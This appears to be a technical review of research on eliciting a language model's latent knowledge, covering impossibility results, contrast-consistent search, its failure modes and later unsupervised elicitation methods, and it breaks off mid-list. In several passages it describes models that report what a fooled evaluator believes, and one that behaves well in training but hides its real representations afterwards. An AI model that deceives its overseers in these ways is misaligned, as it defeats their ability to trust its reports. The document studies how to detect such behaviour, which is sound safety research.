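The proof compares two reward functions. One gives 1 for the answer most likely to be true, given what the agent can see, and the other gives 1 for matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right under training conditions, so the same answers are best under both. An agent that matches the evaluator as well as possible, both in and outside training, therefore gets a perfect training score under either reward. A strategy that might produce any agent with a perfect score might produce this one. In at least one situation outside training, the evaluator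 gets the answer wrong, and this agent gives the wrong answer too, even if it knows the right one.

The proof shows that a strategy may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. The theorem would hold whether the strategy did so once in a million runs or every time.

The indifference condition narrows the result further. Friedl and colleagues count a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either, so the premise already contains much of the conclusion. The proof adds that a simulator is among the agents with a perfect score, however many questions the developers use in training, as long as the evaluator would be wrong on some other question. But gradient descent does have inductive biases, and the theorem applies because the developers don't know them. If somebody showed that gradient descent reliably avoids simulators, the theorem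 would no longer apply to the same training run.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the ontology mismatch that worried Christiano and colleagues. They further assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and goes wrong only for lack of information, which they call overly optimistic. These assumptions make honesty easier to define and to teach, so the impossibility result doesn't depend on the hardest features of ELK. But the paper doesn't establish what an honest answer would be when the question is about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

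Several remedies remain open. Inductive bias might favour honesty on its own, or developers could add penalties like those in the Alignment Research Center's contest, so that agents that give the same answers no longer get the same scores. Developers could also improve the evaluator by giving it new ways to observe the facts, which would add arrows to the diagram. Astronomers, for example, inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle confirmed it by telescope in September 1846. Friedl and colleagues doubt, though, that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

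The theorems cover feedback that depends on what the agent does, so another remedy is to look inside the agent. If developers could read its beliefs directly, they could reward it for reporting them, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this kind of feedback. But it is hard to know which patterns inside a model are its beliefs.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed identifying a model's belief by its logical consistency in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, CCS, needs no evaluator or labels, so neither theorem applies to it. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth must be consistent, in that a statement and its denial can't both be true, and that few other features in a language model are likely to have this property.

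The method starts with a set of yes-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the language model on both texts and records its activations at the last word of each. We call the text ending in "Yes" x+ and the one ending in "No" x−.

The next step is normalization. The two texts end in different words, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the word "Yes". To prevent this, the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts.

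For instance, the "Yes" texts of two questions might measure 5.2 and 4.8 along some direction, and the "No" texts −5.2 and −4.8. Subtracting the averages of 5 and −5 puts the "Yes" texts at 0.2 and −0.2 and the "No" texts at −0.2 and 0.2. This removes the large difference due to the final word and leaves a difference between the questions.

A linear probe then turns each set of normalized activations into a score p between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. The researcher adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

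loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term measures inconsistency. It is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything meets this condition, so the second term penalizes low confidence. It is small only if at least one of the two scores is near zero. The second term is also insufficient on its own, because it is zero for a probe that gives zero to every text.

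The method answers a question by averaging p(x+) with 1 − p(x−) and checking whether the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", because a probe with all its answers reversed does just as well. In their tests, Burns and colleagues got around this by trying both readings and keeping the more accurate one.

They also described a way to tell, without labels, which group of answers means "true" and which means "false". If two statements get opposite answers, one must be true and the other false, so the combined statement "both are true" has to be false. Whichever group that combined statement falls into is the "false" group.

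Averaged over five language models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the right answers gave 83.7 per cent. In another test, Burns and colleagues put several absurd answers before each question, including one saying that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent correct, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

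This suggests that CCS can find something other than what the model is about to say. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Burns and colleagues saw similar effects when the preceding answers were correct, so the extra text may have confused the model more than it misled it. People also supplied the answers to the questions in the datasets, so a probe for what people would say would have done just as well as a probe for truth.

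### Any feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as the right answer, what a supervisor would say, or whether the question has an even number of letters. For a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h, the consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because one of them is always 0. So the loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to each question is h.

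The tie doesn't depend on scores of exactly 0 or 1, which a real probe never gives. Suppose someone has tampered with the camera in the vault so skilfully that no person would notice, and the question is whether anyone has tampered with it. A truth feature might give 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.05 to "No", while a simulator feature gives the reverse.

| Invented scores | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
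|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth feature: "yes, someone did" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Simulator feature: "no, nobody did" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| A feature that is undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A feature that rejects both answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |

The loss penalises indecision and contradiction, but it is the same for the truth feature and the simulator feature. The formula treats the two halves of each pair alike, so swapping their scores doesn't change the result. If people would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, the two features have opposite scores on those 100 but the same average loss over all 1,000.

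Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general version for probes with any scores. Given a probe and a rule g, they construct a new probe that follows g on every question and has the same loss as the old one. The new probe keeps the old scores where the old probe's answer agrees with g, and replaces each of the two scores, s, with 1 − s where it disagrees.

This needs a small change to the original formula, which counts a score near 0 as confident but not a score near 1. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while the reversed pair, 0.1 and 0.8, has 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues use the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) in the confidence term, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.02.

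These proofs show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues note that training might not find them. A linear probe may not even be able to express them. For example, there may be no direction in the model's activations that corresponds to whether a question has an even number of letters. Restricting probes to linear ones is a weaker safeguard when there are few questions, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit many arbitrary patterns in a few hundred examples. But testing on new questions reveals when a probe has only memorised its examples. The serious alternatives to truth are other features that the model represents, and what a supervisor would say may well be one of them.

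### What decides between features that pass

If many features have a low loss, the details of the method determine which one it finds. Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by removing one term of the CCS loss at a time. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS reaches 87 to 100 per cent accuracy. With only the confidence term, accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 per cent. With only the consistency term, it fell to between 60 and 70 per cent. Accuracy was still only 58 to 74 per cent when they blocked the trivial solution in which every score is 0.5. The consistency term, which was meant to capture the logic of truth, therefore contributed less than the confidence term, which was added to prevent that trivial solution.

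They explain that the confidence term pulls CCS towards features that are strongly represented. A score near 0 or 1 means that the activations lie far out along the probe's direction. For a probe of fixed length, that happens only in directions along which the activations vary a lot.

Truth might be such a feature, since the two halves of a contrast pair differ mainly in the final word and in which of them is true. But changing "Yes" to "No" also changes whether a supervisor would agree with the text. In experiments described later, Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS can find a more prominent feature instead of the right answer.

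The confidence term could even favour the simulator if the probe's scores reflect how sure the model and the people each are. Suppose a model has learned enough to put the chance of hidden tampering at 70 per cent, while people looking at the same scene would be 95 per cent sure that there was none. The truth feature's confidence loss is then 0.3² = 0.09, and the simulator feature's is 0.05² = 0.0025.

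Schouten and Bloem propose to measure consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. This lets them solve for the best direction exactly instead of searching from random starting weights. The results are about as accurate as those of CCS and do not vary from one random start to the next. The method still does not distinguish a truth feature from a simulator feature because, as they point out, one would expect this kind of consistency from any yes-or-no variable.

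### Why more logic does not help

One might hope to fix the problem by checking more than a statement and its denial. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) treats the first term of the CCS loss as a measure of incoherence and extends it to many related events, each of which can have several wordings. A probe would then have to follow all the rules of probability that connect the events.

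Such checks do remove some wrong answers. For example, there are eight ways to answer "yes" or "no" to the statements "someone tampered with the camera", "the diamond is gone" and "both of these are true", but only four are consistent, because the last answer must be "yes" exactly when the first two are. The same kind of rule can expose a probe that reverses every answer. If someone tampered with the camera but the diamond is still there, the reversed probe answers "no" to the first statement but "yes" to the third.

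But each of the four sensible combinations describes a way the world could be. In one, a thief has rigged the camera and taken the diamond. In another, nothing has happened, which is what people watching the footage believe. Both are coherent and can be held with full confidence, so coherence and confidence cannot show which is true. With n independent facts, there are 2ⁿ coherent and fully confident sets of answers, so ten facts allow 1,024. Adding statements built from those ten facts can expose contradictions, but it never reduces that number, because the rules of logic hold in every possible world.

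A method needs more than logic to distinguish the truth from a coherent mistake. It could use labels, facts about how a model stores its own beliefs, or questions on which humans have no opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with more consistency checks to keep having the same problem, because powerful models should be able to simulate the beliefs of other agents, and those beliefs will also pass the checks.

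Real people contradict themselves, so an accurate simulation of one supervisor would sometimes fail a strict consistency test. Coherence checks can therefore catch some crude simulators. They are much less effective against a reporter that reasons carefully with the best human concepts, since careful reasoning removes contradictions without supplying the missing facts. The model's own beliefs may not be fully coherent either. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* suggests that a model's beliefs arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If they conflict more often than a sensible supervisor's views do, a search for the most coherent answers will select the supervisor's.

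## The proposal to list every belief-like feature and choose the model's own

In December 2022 Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, proposed using CCS as one step in a longer procedure, because he did not expect consistency alone to single out a model's belief. Researchers would list every feature in a model that behaves like a belief, then use some further fact to choose the model's own from the list.

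Burns called a feature truth-like if it gives opposite answers to a statement and its denial, so both truth features and simulator features qualify. He guessed that the language models of 2022 represented roughly "what a human would say is true" but not what the models themselves took to be true. He thought that a far stronger successor, which he called GPT-n, might represent both. If he was right, the scores that Burns and colleagues reported can't show which of the two CCS tends to find, because the models they tested had only one. Burns acknowledged this, and his proposal was about models that did not yet exist.

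### Whether there is a belief to find

The procedure works only if GPT-n computes whether a statement is true even when no human knows. Burns argued for this with a thought experiment in which a prompt contains several very hard questions, each followed by a correct answer that no human could have supplied. A good enough text predictor should go on to answer similar questions correctly, as long as it can work the answers out. Representing whether an answer is true would help it do this, much as representing the mood of a film review helps to predict how the review continues. Burns put the chance of such a feature at 75 to 80 per cent, but most of that depended on allowing for a small change to the prompt or the training, which might be needed to produce the feature.

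One researcher who replied accepted the thought experiment but thought it missed the main question. A model might represent the truth in such a complicated way that working out which answer earns the lowest loss is simpler than reading off the true one. Christiano and colleagues had raised the same worry about the translator and the simulator. The researcher still thought it more likely than not that reading off the truth would be simpler, at least for some time after models pass human ability.

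Another reader asked whether a text predictor needs the truth, since the views of generally accurate authors might work just as well. Burns thought this was probably right in many settings, but expected the truth to improve predictions in some.

A predictor must at least keep facts separate from beliefs. For example, if children in a story go to the kitchen for cookies, not knowing that their father has eaten them all, a model has to track the cookies separately from the children's beliefs to predict what they will find. But the story's author knows what the father did, so a model could get the ending right without representing anything that no human knows.

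Burns also worried that GPT-n might know things without connecting them to language. MuZero, for example, plays games at a superhuman level but has never had to relate what it knows to sentences. Whether a language model would make that connection is an empirical question, and researchers can't settle it by testing the model only on things people already know.

### Listing the candidates

Burns then set out three hypotheses. One was that GPT-n would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. For a random question, it might be useful for the model to compute whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so, but it would rarely be useful to compute whether Bill Gates would think so unless the prompt asked about him.

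He also thought researchers could find all of these features by repeating the search. They would run CCS once, then look for another feature with a low loss that is decorrelated from the first, meaning that one feature's answers don't help to predict the other's. They would continue until they found no more. Finally, he supposed that one of these features would be the model's own belief.

If all three hypotheses hold, choosing the model's own feature takes little information. Choosing one feature out of eight, for example, takes three bits, or the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would remain, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

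However, a search for decorrelated features may miss either the truth or the simulator, because the two can be highly correlated. In the invented vault example, they differ on 100 of 1,000 questions. If the answer from each is "yes" half the time, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A search that requires zero correlation could find one but would then have to reject the other. To find both, researchers must either tolerate a high correlation or search on questions that people get wrong about half the time, which they would need some way to recognise.

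The search may also turn up other features long before it reaches the truth, because CCS tends to find directions along which activations vary a lot, and the truth may account for little of that variation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the truth direction accounted for between 0.5 and 29 per cent of the variation, depending on the task. In five of the seven tasks, some direction at right angles to it accounted for more. These figures are for ordinary activations. Contrast pairs should remove some of the competing variation, so CCS may do better than the figures suggest.

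### How many features there are

The claim that there are only a few truth-like features drew much criticism. One critic expected hundreds of worldviews, because language models are good at role-play. These worldviews, such as an anarcho-syndicalist's and a bland liberal's, would disagree in complicated and overlapping ways. Farquhar and colleagues add that the simulated agents need not be human. For example, a model working out what would follow if it were wrong about something might simulate an agent just like itself except for that one mistake. They acknowledge that they have no solid empirical evidence against Burns's hypothesis.

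A geometric argument gives much larger numbers. Suppose a model stores each fact along its own direction, with +1 for the true statement and −1 for its denial. For each direction, a probe can take either +1 or −1 to mean true, so three facts allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 probes. All eight are truth-like because they give opposite answers to a statement and its denial. With 1,000 facts there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such probes.

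The researcher who made this argument doubted that real models store facts so neatly. But a model might well store facts in groups, such as the claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Twenty such groups would allow about a million combinations, and the truth might be one of these combinations and have no direction of its own.

Another reader replied that a model can't learn more features than its parameters have room to store. This limits how many things a model can compute, but the search returns directions in the model's activations, and a researcher can find any number of those with a low CCS loss without exceeding that limit.

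A huge number of candidates might still be manageable, because 1,000 well-chosen yes-or-no facts can in principle pick out one candidate from 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But a fact only helps if the remaining candidates differ on it. To separate the truth from the simulator in this way, researchers need questions that people get wrong but whose answers the researchers know.

### A search that found twenty probes

No one seems to have carried out Burns's whole proposal. Fabien Roger came closest in March 2023, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He ran CCS 20 times each on UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which had only learned to predict text. He required each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones so that the probe couldn't reuse their information.

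Accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, removing the first direction CCS found lowered the next probe's accuracy from 92 to 91 per cent. Combinations of good probes were often good too, so Roger concluded that it would take at least 20 bits to identify the model's belief. But accuracy was weak evidence that a probe had found anything special. Probes with random weights averaged 75 per cent on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring keeps the more accurate of a probe's two readings.

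Burns replied that the 20 directions, though distinct, might all be measuring the same feature. The probes' accuracies fit this explanation. If two probes are right 92 and 91 per cent of the time, they must agree on at least 83 per cent of the questions, so they are far from the decorrelated features Burns had proposed to look for.

Roger also tried removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts. This reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained on the right answers to about chance. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. But another reader created artificial data with two independent dimensions that each predicted the answer, and the same operation left nothing for a linear probe to find, so we can't infer the number of features from Roger's result.

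The questions came from standard datasets, where people would almost always give the true answer. Even a complete list of features from them would not have shown whether the model had a belief of its own. That would require comparing the probes' answers on questions where the model knows more than people do.

### The 50/50 test

Burns suggested a way to make such a comparison without knowing the right answers. Suppose the list contains only two features, "what a human would say" and "what GPT-n believes". Researchers would choose questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The model's belief should be confident on these, while the human feature should be close to 50/50 because a human would say "I don't know".

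The CCS loss is a hundred times higher for the undecided human feature than for the confident belief (top row of the table below). Roger notes that a constant score of 0.4 for both answers lowers the undecided feature's loss from 0.25 to 0.2.

The loss instead favors the feature for people's beliefs over the one for the model's own if people are confident and wrong while the model is unsure, as in the earlier example of hidden tampering (the bottom row).

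| Invented scores for "Yes" and "No" | Simulator feature | Its loss | Model's belief | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People have no opinion, the model is sure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| People are fooled, the model is sure | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| People are fooled, the model is unsure | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.09 |

In a mixture of questions from the top and bottom rows, the model's belief has the lower average loss only if at least 27 per cent come from the top row. Researchers who collected hard questions without checking what people thought about them could therefore choose the simulator.

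One critic made this objection, pointing out that people are often confident when someone is deceiving them or when they overlook a subtle fact that the model picks up. Burns replied that researchers can choose any questions for this step, including ones on which they know people have no real opinion. The critic agreed that this "might just work".

The reply is good, because the test only has to identify the right feature once. The owner of the vault could then use that feature on questions where people are fooled. But this assumes that the same direction carries the model's beliefs about, say, an unsolved problem in chemistry and about the diamond. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence against this, since its truth probes for different tasks mostly point in very different directions.

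A probe can also give confident scores that don't reflect any knowledge. Roger found that CCS probes were often very overconfident on questions outside their training data, sometimes giving high scores to both "Yes" and "No". Their average loss was sometimes worse than the 0.2 that a constant guess would get. A confident score on a question that nobody can answer might therefore be noise. One reader suggested checking this by using CCS on scientific claims that researchers expect to settle soon, then waiting for the results. That could also show whether the model is right where people had no opinion.

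### Candidates that pass the test

The 50/50 test separates the model's belief from an ignorant human's, but some other candidates could be just as confident. Burns considered one of them, "what a misaligned AI system would say", and suggested that a simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying. Researchers who had both features could identify the lies as the answers on which the two disagree. The lies should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones, so researchers could tell which feature is which. Burns called this a very rough sketch. It would not work on an agent that is sincerely wrong, such as the near-copy that Farquhar and colleagues describe, because such an agent has no lies to keep track of.

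If the model is deceptive, the truth might also be missing from the list. One critic imagined a model that recognises when it is in training and performs superhuman tasks there, but afterwards produces only activations that match what a human would believe. The critic thought researchers would need a check during training to make sure they were selecting against the human simulator. Burns's proposal doesn't cover this case, because he assumed from the start that GPT-n does not try to hide its representations.

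A list might be useful even if no one can tell which feature is the model's own belief. One reader proposed looking for any prominent, consistent feature that separates a new plan from plans that are obviously safe, and treating the plan as dangerous if there is one. Christiano and colleagues suggested a similar fallback of training many reporters and heeding an alarm from any of them. The reader's method catches every plan that the model believes is bad, provided that the search can find the model's belief.

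But it also raises false alarms, and how many depends on whether Burns's first hypothesis is true. If each feature wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe plans, independently of the others, three features would together flag about 3 per cent, 20 would flag 18 per cent, and 1,024 would flag nearly all.

### Later reviews

In January 2024 a reviewer of Burns's essay rated it highly and considered it much more careful than the CCS paper about what the results showed. The reviewer no longer thought CCS in its original form was a promising way to elicit knowledge, and believed that its performance came mainly from the contrast pairs rather than the loss. The reviewer guessed that language models have no single direction for truth, so linear probes probably won't solve ELK in the worst case but might still work on average. Another reader wrote that the essay's ideas had held up, but had spread partly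 because people thought too highly of the experiments.

Burns later worked with Wen, Ankner and colleagues on *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which takes a different approach to the same problem. Its method, the one that failed to favor poems mentioning the sun, does not list candidate features.

Farquhar and colleagues polled themselves at the end of 2023. They were more than 95 per cent confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly in making AI systems safe, and about 70 per cent confident that unsupervised consistency methods in general were unlikely to. They thought the model's own knowledge might be hard to recognise even in a short list of features, and they saw no evidence that CCS had recovered it.

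## Experiments that pit truth against a more prominent feature

Many features can pass a consistency test, and only an experiment can show which one an unsupervised method finds. Researchers usually take questions with known answers, add an unrelated feature, run the method, and check whether its results follow the answers or the added feature.

### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues started with film reviews. Each contrast pair consisted of two copies of a review, one followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive and the other by a statement that it was negative. They added a random word to the end of both texts, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

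They tested CCS alongside two simpler methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. K-means sorts the differences into two groups by similarity. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary probe on the right answers. Their main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and they ran each method 50 times with different random seeds.

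On plain reviews, all three unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by their last word instead. Many of the 50 CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, but others didn't. The probe trained on the right answers still worked, so the model still represented the sentiment.

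The methods did not always detect the extra word instead of the right answer. When the task was to name the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still did well at identifying the right answer. The two words also had less effect with T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training in following instructions, than with T5-11B, the model it came from.

CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracies would. This fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that the consistency term contributes little to CCS's results.

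### What Alice thinks

Real datasets rarely contain anything like a stray "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural feature, a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and did badly on the actual sentiment. This happened after one mention of her opinion with Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several with T5-FLAN-XXL.

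Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only have detected whether the same word appeared twice, since every text contained both Alice's word and the proposed answer. This explanation is simpler than the apparent one, that the probe reports what somebody believes.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The prompt showed Alice correctly naming the topics of short texts, except that she refused to say "company" because she was against capitalism. The prompt then gave a new text without her answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic.

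A repeated word can't explain that result. But the prompt ended by asking for Alice's choice, so her answer was arguably the correct one. The effect also seems fragile, since T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate on every topic, and Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on any of three models.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt, without adding any distraction, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt asked whether an answer was true. A second added instructions to take questions literally and not to fall for myths, and a third presented these as instructions given to a Professor Smith. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did better with the second and third prompts than with the first. The differences were less consistent in the other two models.

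They argue that a method that detected the model's knowledge would not depend on such details. That may be too strict, because an instruction to avoid myths could change what the model works out. But without knowing the right answers, a researcher has no good way to choose between the prompts.

### Normalising each group separately

The word "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so it should cancel out when the probe compares them. It can still mislead the probe, and Laurito and colleagues suggest this is because a model also represents combinations of features, such as the last word together with the proposed answer.

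Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "positive" and "negative" texts measure 1.5 and −1.5 along some direction when the last word is "Banana", but 0.5 and −0.5 when it is "Shed". The averages over all reviews are 1 and −1. The usual normalization subtracts these averages, so a "Banana" pair becomes 0.5 and −0.5, and a "Shed" pair becomes −0.5 and 0.5. A probe along this direction gives opposite scores to the two texts of every pair, as CCS requires, but its answer depends only on the last word.

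Their repair, cluster normalization, first averages the two activations in each pair, which keeps what the two texts share, such as the last word. It then groups pairs with similar averages and normalises each group separately. In the example, subtracting 1.5 and −1.5 from the "Banana" texts leaves zero for both, and the same happens to the "Shed" texts, so the misleading direction disappears.

Laurito and colleagues tested this mainly on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first two rows of the table come from film reviews, and the other three come from true and false claims about the world, with prompts modelled on those of Farquhar and colleagues.

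| Accuracy on the right answers, per cent | CCS | CCS, cluster-normalised | PCA | PCA, cluster-normalised | Probe trained on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random last words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Claims, literal instructions | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Claims, Professor Smith | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

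Cluster normalization helped a great deal when the distraction was random words. When it was Alice's opinion, normalization helped CCS but made almost no difference to PCA. Her opinion was a weaker distraction to begin with than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, since only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B predicted it. Normalization had no effect on the differences between prompts.

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge that it simulates, and the vault example shows why. The two texts of a pair don't differ in whether the diamond is safe or in whether a person would think so. Normalization would remove the simulator feature if the grouping happened to split the questions by what people think, but it would remove the truth feature if the grouping split them by the facts. The method assumes that the averages contain no information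 about the truth. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but may need more study.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. It gives each candidate set a score:

score = α × (sum of log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − contradictions

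The sum measures mutual predictability, using the probability that the model gives to each label when it is shown all the others. For example, a model that has seen "honesty is more harmless than lying" marked true should easily predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true, because the same concept explains both. The number α sets how much weight mutual predictability gets relative to contradictions.

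If the model gives each of four hidden labels a probability of 0.9, the log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. At 0.6 each, they sum to −2.04. Multiplying these sums by α, which starts at 50, gives about −21 and −102.

Marking everything "true" would score well on mutual predictability alone, so the second term subtracts points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem correct. Since α is large, a single contradiction lowers the score only slightly, so the search also removes contradictions directly.

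The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, the search tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score. It accepts the new set of labels if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it still accepts the set with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a temperature that declines from 10 towards 0.01. For example, it accepts a fall of 2 with a probability of 82 per cent when T is 10 and 14 per cent when T is 1. This lets the search escape from a bad start early on and makes it stricter later.

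Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 models that had only learned to predict text. The three tasks were to judge proposed solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a user (Alpaca), and say which of two blog posts a man had written. The table compares CCS probes, models fine-tuned or prompted with ICM's labels, and models that learned from outside labels.

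| Accuracy, per cent | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The outside labels were the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they were ordinary people's judgements. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies during training, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

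The gender task is the most relevant to human simulators. Five people who tried it got only 60 per cent right. If ICM had found the answers those people would give, it should have scored about the same, but it scored nearly 80 per cent. So a coherence objective can elicit an ability that people lack. But people had little basis for their answers in this task, and it did not pit the truth against a confident, widely shared mistake.

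TruthfulQA comes closer to that choice, since its wrong answers are often popular myths. ICM's score of 91 per cent suggests that it mostly picked the truth over the myths. But people have already debunked these myths in writing, so the correct answer is also what a well-informed person would say.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find a concept that isn't salient to the model, as the test with poems about the sun showed. Anthropic, the AI company where many of them worked, adds in a blog post that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because the prompt has to hold many examples.

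Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Models did better with ICM's labels. They suspect that these labels more closely match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes also match that understanding, and they would be hard to spot by checking only how well the labels fit together.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate as ways of optimising, exactly or approximately, the joint likelihood of a model's answers. It argues that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the data well. This is less reassuring for questions that people get wrong, because a model trained on human writing could well give a high joint likelihood to a set of false beliefs that many people hold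 together.

### Simpler methods that do almost as well

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing ICM. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, ran the published code on Alpaca. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65 per cent. They checked their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

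ICM also takes a lot of compute, because each step scores every label found so far. By their estimate, labelling n examples takes at least n²/2 runs of the model, or about 33,000 for 256 examples.

They tried a much faster method, bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model first answers a set of questions without any examples. Eight of those answers then go into a new prompt as if they were correct, and the model labels questions again. The new answers become the examples in a final, longer prompt, which held 128 of them in the main tests. This method labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256.

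On these datasets, simple methods closed most of the gap to training on correct labels, partly because examples help even when their labels are wrong. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a percentage point of a prompt with several correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K, the model scored about 61 per cent with random labels and about 68 per cent with correct labels.

On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model was right about 75 per cent of the time with no examples, compared with the roughly 65 per cent that Wen and colleagues had reported. A stray space at the end of the original prompt may explain some of the difference. At 75 per cent, the model's direct answers were already much better than people's, and ICM added less than it had seemed to.

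Shrivastava and colleagues also found a possible leak in TruthfulQA. The consistency rule grouped answers to the same question if they had the same correct label. A group could therefore contain several false answers, and if the model correctly labelled one as false, the rule marked the others false too. This may have inflated ICM's score on the dataset where popular misconceptions matter most.

They conclude that these datasets are too easy to show whether a method would work on questions people can't answer. They warn that simple techniques may fail where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong". One reader of their post worried that developers would stop at the smallest fix that passes the latest test.

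### The professor's answer

Canavan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then built harder tests. The first used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and the model had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In another, one solution had extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks. In a third, one solution was written in the past or future tense.

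They compared a wide range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text:

- prompting with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, and with bootstrapped ones;
- CCS, PCA and random probes;
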